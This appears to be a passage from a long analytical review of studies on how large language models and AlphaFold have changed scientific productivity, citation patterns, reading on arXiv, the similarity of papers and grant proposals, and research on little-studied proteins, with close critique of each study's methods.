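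Renault and colleagues found the same kind of false gain in the real arXiv data when they flagged papers at random or by neutral keywords, or used only the years before ChatGPT. A reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), accepts that the problem is mathematically possible but reports that the positive association persists in four designs that avoid it, including one that doesn't use an adoption date. The same designs showed no effect in data from before ChatGPT. LLM users probably did increase their output more than others, but the original percentages are less certain, and this evidence doesn't show how much of the increase LLMs caused.

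### Complex prose as a sign of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also scored the complexity of each abstract using the length of its sentences and words. Preprints with more complex abstracts were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 if they were unflagged, but less likely if they were flagged. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

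The effect is modest. Among unflagged arXiv preprints, those with abstracts 25 points higher on the complexity scale had about 10% higher odds of publication. Among flagged preprints, the odds were about 20% lower. Both differences shrink to about 5% after controlling for month and field. These controlled figures are more reliable because flagged preprints are newer on average and had less time to get published.

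Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that if editors and reviewers can no longer use prose as a rough guide to quality, they may rely more on an author's reputation and institution. That would direct more attention to scientists who are already well known, which could narrow the focus of science.

### What Bing users read on arXiv

The strongest evidence on reading comes from arXiv's web logs, which often record the site each visitor came from. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which added the language model GPT-4 to the Bing search engine. Kusumegi and colleagues compared arXiv visitors from Bing with those from Google over the first 25 weeks of that year.

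The logs contained 246 million visits to individual papers for which the source was known. The team kept only visitors who had come from the same search engine both before and after the launch. They excluded AI papers and visitors with more than 1,000 visits, who were probably bots. They compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

Bing users' visits to books rose by 26.3% relative to Google users' visits, counting anything that OpenAlex lists as a book or book chapter, including some items on arXiv. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that an LLM can find relevant passages inside long texts that an ordinary search would miss. The median age of the works that Bing users opened fell by about two months (0.18 years), and these works had fewer citations.

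This test avoids the problem with the output estimates because it doesn't need a detector and Microsoft chose the launch date. But the logs combine visits from the chatbot with visits from Bing's ordinary results. Kusumegi and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, since many Bing visitors never used the chatbot.

That argument holds only if Bing and Google users would otherwise have changed in the same way. Tracking the same visitors throughout prevents newcomers to Bing from altering the averages, but regular users may have started asking Bing different questions once it had a chatbot. The test also covers less than five months of one early product.

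### What adopters cite

To see whether citations changed too, Kusumegi and colleagues linked the preprints to 101.6 million references and repeated the comparison of adopters with non-adopters. Overall, adopters cited 11.9% more books, and their references were 0.379 years younger and 2.34% less cited. The paper describes adopters as 11.9% "more likely" to cite books, but the model estimated how many books they cited. The results by archive were:

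| Archive | Books cited | Median age of references | Citations to each reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +14.1% | −0.436 years | −4.29% |
| bioRxiv | +7.81% | −0.222 years | −0.80% |
| SSRN | +2.50% (could be chance) | −0.422 years | −0.92% (could be chance) |

The problem with adoption dates is less serious here, because the median age of an author's references doesn't change just because the author posts more papers.

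The papers cited by LLM adopters may have fewer citations simply because they are newer. The team counted all citations received by July 2024, so older papers had more time to accumulate them. The model doesn't adjust for this, so it can't show that adopters prefer less-cited papers to highly cited ones of the same age. It does show that adopters did not shift towards highly cited work, which was the main fear.

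The supplement to the paper also includes a check that weakens the result on books. For preprints from 2023 and 2024, the team compared flagged papers with unflagged ones, first across all authors and then only among papers with the same first or last author:

| Difference in flagged papers | All authors | Same first or last author |
|---|---|---|
| Books cited, arXiv | +8% | +2% to +4% |
| Books cited, bioRxiv | +7% | About +1% |
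| Books cited, SSRN | +28% | +5% to +7% |
| Median age of references, arXiv | −1.6 years | About −0.5 years |
| Median age of references, bioRxiv | −0.6 years | About −0.3 years |
| Median age of references, SSRN | −1.4 years | −0.3 to −0.6 years |

Among papers by the same author, none of the differences in citations to books is statistically significant at the 5% level. Most of the original gap in book citations therefore seems to come from differences between scientists who use LLMs and those who don't. The finding that papers written with LLMs cite newer work mostly holds up, though the gap is much smaller. Kusumegi and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their main findings, which is fair for the age of references but too generous for books.

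Comparing papers by the same author could also understate the effect. Someone who uses an LLM to find sources may do so for every paper, including those whose abstracts the detector doesn't flag. The flagged and unflagged papers would then have similar references even if the LLM had changed the references in both.

### Whether this contradicts the online-journal study

Evans found that online access led authors to cite newer work, and Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLM users also cite newer work. Evans considered this part of a narrowing, while Kusumegi and colleagues considered it part of a broadening. Neither interpretation follows from the age of references alone, since an author can cite recent papers on one subject or many.

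Evans measured how concentrated citations were across all authors, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues measured the average traits of each author's sources. Those averages don't show how much different authors' sources overlap.

Suppose that 100 authors each cite a different well-known article from 2010 and, after adopting an LLM, all cite the same little-known book chapter from 2022. Their sources would count as more diverse on all three of Kusumegi and colleagues' measures, even though the number of distinct works they cite would have fallen from 100 to one. The real change was surely nothing like this, but the published results can't rule out a milder version.

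The findings count against one part of Evans's explanation, that links and ranked results steer researchers towards papers that are already widely cited. If AI search did this strongly, Bing users should have moved towards highly cited papers after February 2023, but they moved slightly towards less cited ones.

### What the detector misses

Kusumegi and colleagues list several limitations. They ran their detector only on abstracts, and it probably misses authors who heavily edit an LLM's text. It can't identify which member of a team used the LLM, so they count every co-author of a flagged preprint as an adopter. Authors chose whether to use LLMs, so selection could explain some of the differences. The data end before the arrival of reasoning models and research agents, which search the literature on their own.

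Detecting LLM use from writing style is an indirect way to study reading, because researchers can use an LLM to find sources and still write every word themselves. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) compared a different detector's results with authors' own statements about AI use in economics working papers posted through October 2026. The detector flagged the prose of only about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use, and only one in eight flagged papers disclosed any. Of the disclosures that described what AI was used for, about four in five mentioned tasks such as coding, data preparation or literature search, which leave little trace in the prose.

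### Later studies of LLM users' references

Two studies from 2026 also found broader references among LLM users. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics papers. Those with LLM-assisted abstracts cited more references than other recent papers, and the references covered a wider range of topics. The study measured this range with Rao–Stirling diversity, which is higher when references are spread over many topics and when those topics are less closely related. This is a direct measure of breadth within each paper, unlike the age of references or the number of books cited. The LLM-assisted papers themselves covered fewer topics than the others, so broader references don't imply that the research itself is broader.

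*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. In 2025, 37.4% of references were to work outside the citing paper's field, 6.1% more than the trend before 2023 would predict. Scientists whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI writing also published in a wider range of fields than similar scientists whose papers showed few signs. This gap existed before 2023, when hardly anyone could have used an LLM, and then widened. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists who already published more widely were more likely to adopt LLMs, and that using LLMs then widened their range further.

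Their study also found that after 2022, papers in the major fields became more evenly spread across more than 3,000 topics, as measured by the Gini coefficient. By this measure, scientists as a group broadened their focus, though growth in the number of papers could account for some of the change.

Other evidence points towards concentration. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the 2025 study, checked 111 million references for works that don't exist. It estimated that papers in four large collections contained almost 147,000 invented references in 2025. Papers with invented references also favoured more productive and more highly cited scientists in their real references than similar papers did.

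This finding is in tension with the 2025 result, but both can be true. A famous scientist's new paper has few citations, so researchers can cite younger, less-cited papers and still favour prominent people. On arXiv, papers with invented references also had less experienced last authors, who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors in the comparison group. Less experienced researchers may cite well-known scientists more often even without AI, and Zhao and colleagues did not match papers on experience when they compared the real references.

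### Different models choose the same papers

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether varied reference lists could still add up to a narrow set of papers. The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training one AI model to imitate another. They gave 120 writing tasks to each of eleven models from three companies. Each task included 30 randomly drawn papers, of which the model could cite at most ten. The researchers hid the citation counts and journals and replaced the authors and dates with false ones, so the models had to choose by title and abstract.

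The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of all citations, depending on the model, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. The Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, was between 0.0120 and 0.0157, compared with 0.0091 for random choices. The models largely agreed on which papers to choose, even when they came from different companies. Even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration.

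Eight experts completed 53 of the same tasks, and their choices were no more concentrated than random ones. That doesn't necessarily make them better judges than the models, because one expert completed 41 of the 53 tasks, and someone with consistent views about which papers are good should also choose some of them repeatedly. The models' concentration also depended on the limit of ten papers. Without it, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no clear preference.

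The experiment shows how LLMs could concentrate citations without favouring famous authors or producing any list that looks narrow. But it used one topic and supplied the papers, so it doesn't show what happens when researchers search for themselves and edit the result.

### AI tools that search the literature

Deep-research tools search repeatedly, read what they find and write a report with references. Their citations depend partly on which articles they can open. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared AI tools with an existing review of 102 articles on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. Some websites blocked the tools from opening even free articles. One database searched only titles, abstracts and keywords, so it missed articles that used the term only in the main text.

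Free access also seems to make models more likely to suggest a work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that 77% to 92% of the real works that ten models cited were free to read, compared with a typical 50% to 55% of the literature. If researchers adopt these suggestions, work behind paywalls could lose citations whatever its subject or quality. Both studies tested only the tools, so they can't show how many suggestions researchers would keep.

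## Whether papers have become more alike since language models arrived

Even if scientists who use LLMs cite more varied sources, their papers could still be growing more alike. Two studies from late 2026 compared the full texts of papers and seem to disagree. Bekkerman and colleagues found little change in the average distance between papers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at least outside biomedicine. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, found that the share of a paper's text that closely resembles recent work more than tripled.

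### The average distance between two papers

Bekkerman and colleagues analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They took physics, mathematics and computer science papers from arXiv, and health and life sciences papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They measured each term's share of each paper, first using all words and then using only scientific terms, which they identified using a list of Wikipedia page and section names. For each year, they drew random pairs of papers and averaged the distance between the two papers in each pair.

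Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, compares each paper with a blend of the two. If a term has share *p* in one paper and *q* in the other, its share in the blend is m = (p + q) / 2. The distance, summed over all terms, is

√(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

A term that is equally common in both papers adds nothing, because p/m is 1 and its logarithm is 0, while a term that appears in only one paper counts in full, because p/m is 2 and its logarithm is 1. So if two papers share a fraction *s* of their terms and use those terms equally often, the distance between them is √(1 − s). For example, two papers that share half their terms are 0.71 apart.

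A change in distance that looks tiny can still matter. The typical distance in the study was about 0.98, which corresponds to an overlap of 4%. In computer science, the average distance fell by 0.016 over the decade. A fall of that size from 0.98 would raise the overlap from 4% to 7%.

### Trends before and after 2022

To test whether papers began to converge faster after 2022, Bekkerman and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the yearly averages, with the join at 2022. They also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Here the hypotheses were that the slope stayed the same and that the decline sped up. The results for scientific terms were:

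| Discipline | Change per year to 2022 (thousandths) | Change per year after 2022 (thousandths) | Evidence for a faster decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 | 3.4 to 1 against |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 | 5.2 to 1 against |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 | 5.3 to 1 against |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 | 7 to 1 in favour |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 | 1.4 to 1 in favour |

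Diversity was almost flat in physics and mathematics throughout. The result for the life sciences is inconclusive. The result for the health sciences depends on 2025, and without that year the evidence is slightly against a faster decline. The change of slope in the health sciences is statistically significant if the trend lines join at 2023, but not if they join at 2022, a difference the team attributes to publication delays. Even by 2025, the average distance in the health sciences was only 0.0014 below the earlier trend, equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points more overlap.

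The team also tried joins at every year from 2017 to 2021 and found no significant change in any discipline. When they resampled the 5.5 million individual pairs instead of using yearly averages, every change at 2022 became significant. But so did the changes at an arbitrary join in 2019, so with that many pairs, statistical significance means very little.

There are only three yearly averages after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out a faster decline, though they do limit how large it could be.

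### Standard phrases in biomedical papers

The table's figures for the health and life sciences come from papers with 105 standard phrases removed. In the unfiltered version, which is based on all words, the yearly decline more than quadrupled after 2022 in both disciplines, which looks like an effect of LLMs.

Bekkerman and colleagues examined the most common terms and found that much of the similarity came from the format of the papers. Journals increasingly include the same statements about licences, data and each author's role. Removing phrases such as "creative commons attribution" and "conflict of interest" from the scientific terms eliminated most of the decline.

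The filter is necessary, but choosing which phrases to remove takes judgement. The list also includes "study design", "statistical analysis" and "data processing", which can describe the research itself. If biomedical researchers were converging on the same methods, removing these phrases would hide some of that convergence. But the team thinks the remaining decline probably comes from standard phrases they missed.

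### Computer science since 2015

Papers in computer science have become steadily more alike since at least 2015, so LLMs can't have started the trend, which slowed slightly after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues think the field has converged on deep learning and, more recently, generative AI. Between 2015 and 2025, "deep learning" rose from the 152nd to the 31st most common term in computer science, while "large language models" rose from outside the top 1,000 to 21st.

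Conference papers also show how quickly a topic can grow. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Fewer than 340 a year had a keyword containing "language model" until 2022, compared with 3,720 in 2025, or 19% of that year's papers. These counts track language models as a research topic and don't show whether they were used to write the papers.

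A field can also become less diverse on average without any of its parts narrowing. If AI grew from 30% to 60% of computer science papers, the chance that two random papers are both about AI would rise from 9% to 36%, and the average distance between papers would fall even if AI papers stayed as varied as before. The five conferences accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, so such a shift probably explains part of the trend.

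Longer reference lists may also explain some of the measured convergence in computer science. "Neural information processing systems", the name of a conference, rose from 107th to 15th among the most common terms, and "association for computational linguistics" rose from 519th to 86th. Such names appear mostly in references, and the reference sections of computer science papers nearly doubled in length over the decade. Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard phrases only from biomedical papers, so they may have overestimated how much computer science topics converged.

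### Passages that resemble recent work

Doron-Arad and Mossel looked for close matches instead of average distances. They searched CORE, a large database of open-access papers, for eight subjects: astrophysics, bioinformatics, chemistry, climate change, machine learning, medicine, psychology and quantum computing. For each subject and year from 2015 to 2025, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 papers from the previous five years. Because the comparison pool was always the same size, the growth of the literature didn't give later papers more possible matches.

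They divided the papers into overlapping passages of 160 words and converted each passage into an embedding. Two passages matched if their embeddings were very similar (at least 0.84 out of 1) and they shared at least six specialised terms. They excluded pairs that shared an author or an identical run of five words, which removed most copying and self-repetition.

On average, 0.432% of a paper's text matched recent work in 2015–2020. By 2025 the average was 1.343%, or 3.1 times as much, and it had risen in all eight subjects. It rose mainly because a larger share of papers had a match, reaching 25.2% in 2025. In those papers, about 5% of the text matched on average (1.343 divided by 0.252), or one or two passages in a 5,000-word paper. That percentage has changed little over time.

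Authors rarely cited the papers that theirs resembled. Matched pairs of papers rose from 290 in 2015 to 1,310 in 2025, but pairs in which the later paper was found to cite the earlier one rose only from 27 to 36. The matches may often be accidental, since two authors can describe the same background without reading each other's work.

The researchers ran several checks:

- **Another database.** In Europe PMC, a biomedical archive, they repeated the search for machine learning, climate change and psychology. Matched text rose from 1.556% in 2015–2020 to 2.972% in 2025. Very few papers appeared in both databases.
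- **Unrelated subjects.** When they compared bioinformatics papers with climate papers, they found almost no matches, even with a looser rule.
- **Artificial examples.** On constructed pairs of passages, 99.6% of the matches were correct, and the method found 81.1% of the true ones. Real papers may be harder.
- **Methods sections.** The increase remained after they excluded technical descriptions of methods, which authors often write in a standard way.

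But keeping the pool at 3,000 papers may not fully remove the effect of growth. CORE ranks search results by relevance, and Doron-Arad and Mossel took the first suitable results for each year. As more papers on a subject appear, those at the top of the list may fit the search term more closely and so be more alike. The increase appeared in both the higher- and lower-ranked halves of the sample in every subject except astrophysics. This makes ranking a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because both halves came from the top of the list.

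A separate check on arXiv did not use ranked results. It compared papers listed under all three of the archive's categories for language, machine learning and AI with every such paper from the previous five years. Matched text rose from about 0.12% in 2015–2020 to 0.34% in 2025. But the comparison pool grew substantially in this check, which alone would raise the number of matches, so this is weaker evidence that the papers changed.

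### How both results can be true

Close matches are so rare that they can multiply without changing the average distance between papers. For each year, Doron-Arad and Mossel compared 300 papers with 3,000 others in each of eight subjects, or 7.2 million pairs in total. About one pair in 25,000 was a close match in 2015, and about one in 5,500 was in 2025.

If every additional matched pair had gone from no overlap to identical text, the average distance would have fallen by 1,020 divided by 7.2 million, or 0.00014. That is less than a hundredth of the decline in computer science, and the real effect would be far smaller because most of the text in matched papers doesn't match. Random pairs from a whole discipline would also contain fewer matches than pairs on the same subject. Bekkerman and colleagues' method therefore couldn't have detected the increase in matches.

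Conversely, if every paper in a field adopted the same few dozen technical terms, the average distance between papers would fall even if no two papers had a similar passage. The average distance shows how widely a field's papers are spread, and close matches show how often a paper has a near neighbour.

Doron-Arad and Mossel's own data are consistent with this. When they compared random passages from different bioinformatics papers, the share of pairs above the similarity threshold stayed very low and roughly stable. This is slightly puzzling because every match is a pair above that threshold, but such pairs may be too rare for a random sample to show the increase in matches.

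### A rise that began before ChatGPT

Matched text was stable until 2020 and began to rise in 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. To estimate when the rise began, Doron-Arad and Mossel compared the yearly averages with lines that were flat up to a certain year and then rose steadily. A rise starting in 2021 fitted best. They tried all 39.9 million possible orders of the 11 yearly averages, and only 720 fitted this well, which gives a p-value of 0.000018.

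This p-value shows that the years are very unlikely to have fallen into this order by chance, but not how certain we can be that the rise began in 2021 instead of 2022.

The averages still suggest that a substantial part of the rise came early. If the share had risen steadily from 0.432% in 2020 to 1.343% in 2025, it would have averaged 0.98% over 2021–2025, close to the actual average of 0.976%. With a steady rise, 40% of the increase would have happened by 2022.

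LLMs can hardly explain the rise in matches before 2023. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimated LLM use in 1.2 million papers from the increase in words that LLMs use unusually often. Use started to rise in early 2023 and reached 19% of papers that year, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. In December 2025 it was 89%. If LLMs were the main cause of the matches, the rise should have been much steeper after 2023 than before. Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that LLMs sped up a convergence that was already under way, but their study doesn't identify what started it.

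### Similar wording or similar questions

Papers on different questions can still become more alike in wording. Wording has clearly changed. Of the 14,484 common words that Bekkerman and colleagues tracked, 796 surged after 2022, including "underscore" and "establish", while 199 declined, including "good" and "happen". Holzwarth and colleagues found that before 2023, authors in countries where most people aren't native English speakers used words typical of LLM writing much less often than authors in English-speaking countries did. By 2025, the two groups used them about equally often.

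This kind of convergence could make papers look less original. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) covers 13,847 articles and reports that after 2022, abstracts by first authors in countries where English isn't dominant became less distinctive relative to those from English-dominant countries. We would expect this if LLMs polished everyone's English in the same way, but the study didn't measure who used an LLM.

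Abstracts worded more like others in their field also tend to show more LLM use. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how similar each computer science abstract on arXiv was to its closest match. They estimated that by September 2024, LLMs had modified 23.0% of sentences in the half of abstracts with the closest matches and 18.7% in the other half.

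LLMs may make abstracts more similar, or researchers in crowded areas may use LLMs more because they are in a hurry to publish. To distinguish between these explanations, Liang and colleagues compared papers from 2023 with papers from 2022. The 2023 papers with high LLM use and those with low use were about equally similar to the 2022 papers, so they seem to have come from equally crowded areas. But the papers with high LLM use were more similar to other 2023 papers. This suggests that LLMs caused some of the similarity, but it doesn't show whether they affected the ideas as well as the prose.

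Doron-Arad and Mossel tried to compare ideas directly. They used one AI model to summarise each matched passage in no more than 20 words, and another to judge whether two summaries made the same scientific point, without access to the passages. The second model classified 614 of 9,943 pairs as making the same point. There were 155 of these in 2015–2020 and 459 in 2021–2025, including 139 in 2025. The later period had 3.6 times as many per year.

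This is weaker evidence of shared ideas than it seems. The test covered only passages whose text already matched, so more matches would produce more pairs with the same idea even if the proportion of matches that shared an idea never changed. A passage's main idea also isn't necessarily the paper's. Two studies of different cancers might both include a passage on how early detection improves survival, even though their research questions are unrelated. Doron-Arad and Mossel acknowledge that they didn't measure the originality of a paper's main contribution.

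### Proposals for US research grants

Grant proposals are closer than papers to the choice of research questions, because researchers write them before doing the work. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two large universities gave them about 1,600 confidential NSF proposals and 4,100 NIH proposals from 2021 to 2025, including rejected ones. The team also analysed the public abstracts of 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards.

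They estimated the share of LLM-modified sentences in each abstract from its word frequencies, much as Kusumegi and colleagues did for preprints. To measure distinctiveness, they calculated each abstract's average distance in embedding space from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked these distances from 0 to 100 within each year.

They then compared each investigator's grants with one another, adjusting for field, year and funding. High LLM use (the 75th percentile) was associated with lower distinctiveness than low use (the 25th), by about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards. A gap of that size would move a typical award from the 50th percentile of distinctiveness to the 45th or 46th. The confidential proposals showed the same pattern.

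At the NIH, proposals with high LLM use were also about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding. Those that were funded led to about 5% more papers, but not significantly more highly cited ones. The team found neither advantage at the NSF.

Qian and colleagues also tested whether wording alone explained the lower distinctiveness. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 6,000 abstracts from 2021 while keeping the content, and the average distance from the 2020 awards hardly changed. They concluded that the ideas themselves were probably converging.

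The test leaves out an important case, the comparison of two LLM-assisted abstracts. People wrote the 2020 awards without LLMs, so the test shows that LLM prose is no closer to human prose than other human prose is. By 2024 and 2025, the previous year's awards also contained LLM-assisted text, and two abstracts in the same LLM style might resemble each other more than either resembles a human-written one. The team could check this by rewriting both sides of the comparison with an LLM.

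Proposals with more LLM use differed no more from the same investigator's earlier proposals than those with less, which also makes it less clear that the research questions changed. Researchers seem to have kept their usual subjects but described them in ways closer to what the agency had recently funded. That could reflect a small change in the research or a more conventional presentation.

The result also depends on which LLM's text is used to build the detector. When the team rebuilt it with text from other LLMs, the version based on Google's Gemini showed no significant link with distinctiveness. They suggest that this Gemini model came out too late to resemble what applicants were using in 2023. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Claude model they tested also became available only in 2024, and its results broadly agreed with the original ones.

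Qian and colleagues say they found only correlations, although the headline of Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) presents the link as cause and effect. Researchers might, for example, use LLMs more for their safer proposals. The ranking also can't show whether funded research as a whole has narrowed, because the average rank is about 50 every year, however similar that year's grants are to the previous year's.

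## AlphaFold and research on little-studied proteins

Most studies of AI and the breadth of science compare users with non-users, so part of any difference could come from who chooses to use AI. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, allows a better comparison because DeepMind released its predictions to everyone at once, and biologists gained much more information about some proteins than about others. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that research then shifted towards proteins whose structures had been unknown.

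### What AlphaFold supplied

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which affects what it does in the cell. Reading the amino acid sequence from DNA is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers have published experimental structures for about 130,000 distinct proteins, less than 0.1% of those with known sequences.

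AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms, because two positions that tend to change together across species are probably close together in the folded protein. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 on a scale where assessors treated 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. DeepMind and a partner laboratory put 365,000 predictions online for free in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

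AlphaFold's release added little for proteins that already had an experimental structure, but it provided the first structure for the others. The two groups were fixed before the release, so a scientist's decision to use AlphaFold can't affect which group a protein is in.

### Research on solved and unsolved proteins

Hill and Stein used SwissProt, a database of about 570,000 biologically important proteins. Its curators read the literature and link each protein to papers that focus on it and provide strong evidence. Hill and Stein excluded papers that report structures because they wanted to know what other biologists did with the predictions. They also left out proteins with no prediction, such as those from viruses. Of the remaining 546,646 proteins, 43,855 (8%) had an experimental structure before the release.

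For example, Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-known protein called Tmem81 led the team to propose that three sperm proteins, including Tmem81, do this together, and further experiments supported the idea. SwissProt links the resulting paper to eight proteins. Hill and Stein therefore counted papers in three ways:

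| Counting method | Papers per solved protein, 2017–2020 | Papers per unsolved protein, 2017–2020 | Relative increase for unsolved proteins, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every link between a paper and a protein | 4.83 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Each paper split equally among its proteins | 2.50 | 0.17 | 22% |
| Only papers linked to one protein | 1.59 | 0.09 | 25% |

Solved proteins started with 9 to 18 times as many papers as unsolved ones, so if research on both groups grew by 10%, the average solved protein would gain far more papers. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates, using difference-in-differences. They assumed that the number of papers on each group would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold, as it roughly did from 2017 to 2020. The gap widened and reached 35–40% in 2024, so the paper's abstract gives a range of 15 to 40%.

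If each paper is divided among the proteins it covers, these estimates imply that unsolved proteins' share of the research rose from about 45% to about 50%. That is a substantial shift in a few years, but averages don't show how many proteins benefited. Only 14% of the proteins had any paper between 2017 and 2024, so a few newly popular ones could account for much of the increase.

The increases are also relative, because the number of papers recorded per year fell after 2021, by 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones when every link is counted. The numbers probably fell because curators take time to add recent papers. This delay doesn't bias the comparison if it is the same for both groups. But curators screen out redundant papers, and if they add papers on little-known proteins sooner, the delay alone would look like a shift in research.

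One of Hill and Stein's checks avoids this problem by comparing unsolved proteins with one another. AlphaFold's database has no predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, so they compared proteins on either side of that cutoff, all between 10 and 50 amino acids long. Research grew faster on the proteins with predictions, but the estimate for 2024 ranges from a 2-fold to a 200-fold relative increase. The check therefore supports the direction of the main result but gives almost no information about its size.

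The main result also holds when Hill and Stein count a protein as solved if a similar one has been solved. With the broadest definition, which requires only 30% of the sequence to match, the increase is 7–17%.

To test whether AlphaFold was responsible, they counted citations to its three main papers. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite at least one of them than papers on solved proteins. They concluded that AlphaFold was probably the main cause of the shift. I think this is plausible, but the citations are weak evidence, because only about 2% of the protein papers cited AlphaFold. Even if none of those papers would otherwise have existed, they would explain only a small part of a 35–40% increase. The rest must come from researchers who used predictions without citing them, from work that built on such research, or from other causes.

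### Experiments and early drug development

Researchers continued to solve protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release. Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. For more than 60% of those deposited near the end of this period, researchers had collected the data after the release, so they weren't just finishing old projects.

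One reason to continue experiments is that AlphaFold's predictions can be wrong. An earlier comparison with experimental results found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold places with very high confidence are meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but researchers may need its shape when bound to a drug. Hill and Stein add that experts may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, even if it has become less useful.

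AlphaFold's predictions also made some experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, researchers often start from the known structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they used it about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar solved structure than for other proteins. By early 2024, the gap was below 10 points, because researchers could start from a predicted structure instead.

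Hill and Stein found no clear shift in early drug development. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to or affect a protein, and estimated a relative increase of 2% for unsolved proteins. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so the shift could be as large as the average one in basic research. The data also omit most drug companies' tests, which often go unpublished. Hill and Stein suggest that a structure isn't enough to start a drug project, because biologists first have to establish what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease.

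### Disagreement about new structures

Other studies disagree about whether experimenters also moved towards unfamiliar proteins. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that they did, at least compared with the earlier trend. Before AlphaFold, the share of experimental work on proteins unlike any already in the archive fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than the old trend would predict. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly structures are spread across groups of similar proteins, had been rising and also levelled off.

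Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 530,495 proteins and measured how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with confidence. They then estimated how deposits changed after the release for a fully covered protein relative to one with no confident prediction:

| Type of experimental structure | Relative change |
|---|---|
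| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of already solved proteins | +64% |
| New shapes of already solved proteins | +41% |
| First structure in a group of related proteins | −49% |
| Overall shape unlike any in the archive | −62% |

These figures exaggerate the typical difference, because few proteins have no coverage and the average coverage is 87%. The difference in all structures between the top and bottom quarters of proteins by coverage is 14%. The overall rate of experiments can stay flat, as Hill and Stein found, while a larger share of experiments goes to the proteins that AlphaFold predicts well.

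First structures of proteins became about 31% less common with full AlphaFold coverage, and the remaining ones were more often for proteins whose relatives had already been solved. Mohnen and Gans think a good prediction reduces the value of solving a protein for the first time but makes it easier to study a known protein in new shapes or bound to other molecules. They acknowledge that some of the decline in first structures began before AlphaFold. When they tested a false release date of 2016, they also found a decline.

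That earlier decline may explain part of the disagreement. Mohnen and Gans mainly compare averages before and after the release, while Sun and colleagues compare the later figures with a continuation of the old trend. For example, if the share of experiments on unfamiliar proteins were 60%, 58% and 56% in the three years before a release and 55% in both years after it, the average would have fallen by three percentage points. But the old trend would have given 54% and then 52%, so the share would be one point and then three points higher than expected.

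This probably isn't the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues found that the decline stopped mainly among proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, the same proteins for which Mohnen and Gans found fewer first structures. The two studies also group similar proteins differently and use different samples, so it isn't clear which result is closer to the truth.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45–49% more experimental structures, and more unusual ones. They compared AlphaFold users with researchers who had similar earlier records, but selection could still explain some of the difference.

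Hill and Stein's main result concerns papers on what proteins do, so none of this directly contradicts it. Biologists can use a predicted structure to study a protein even if nobody ever determines its structure by experiment.

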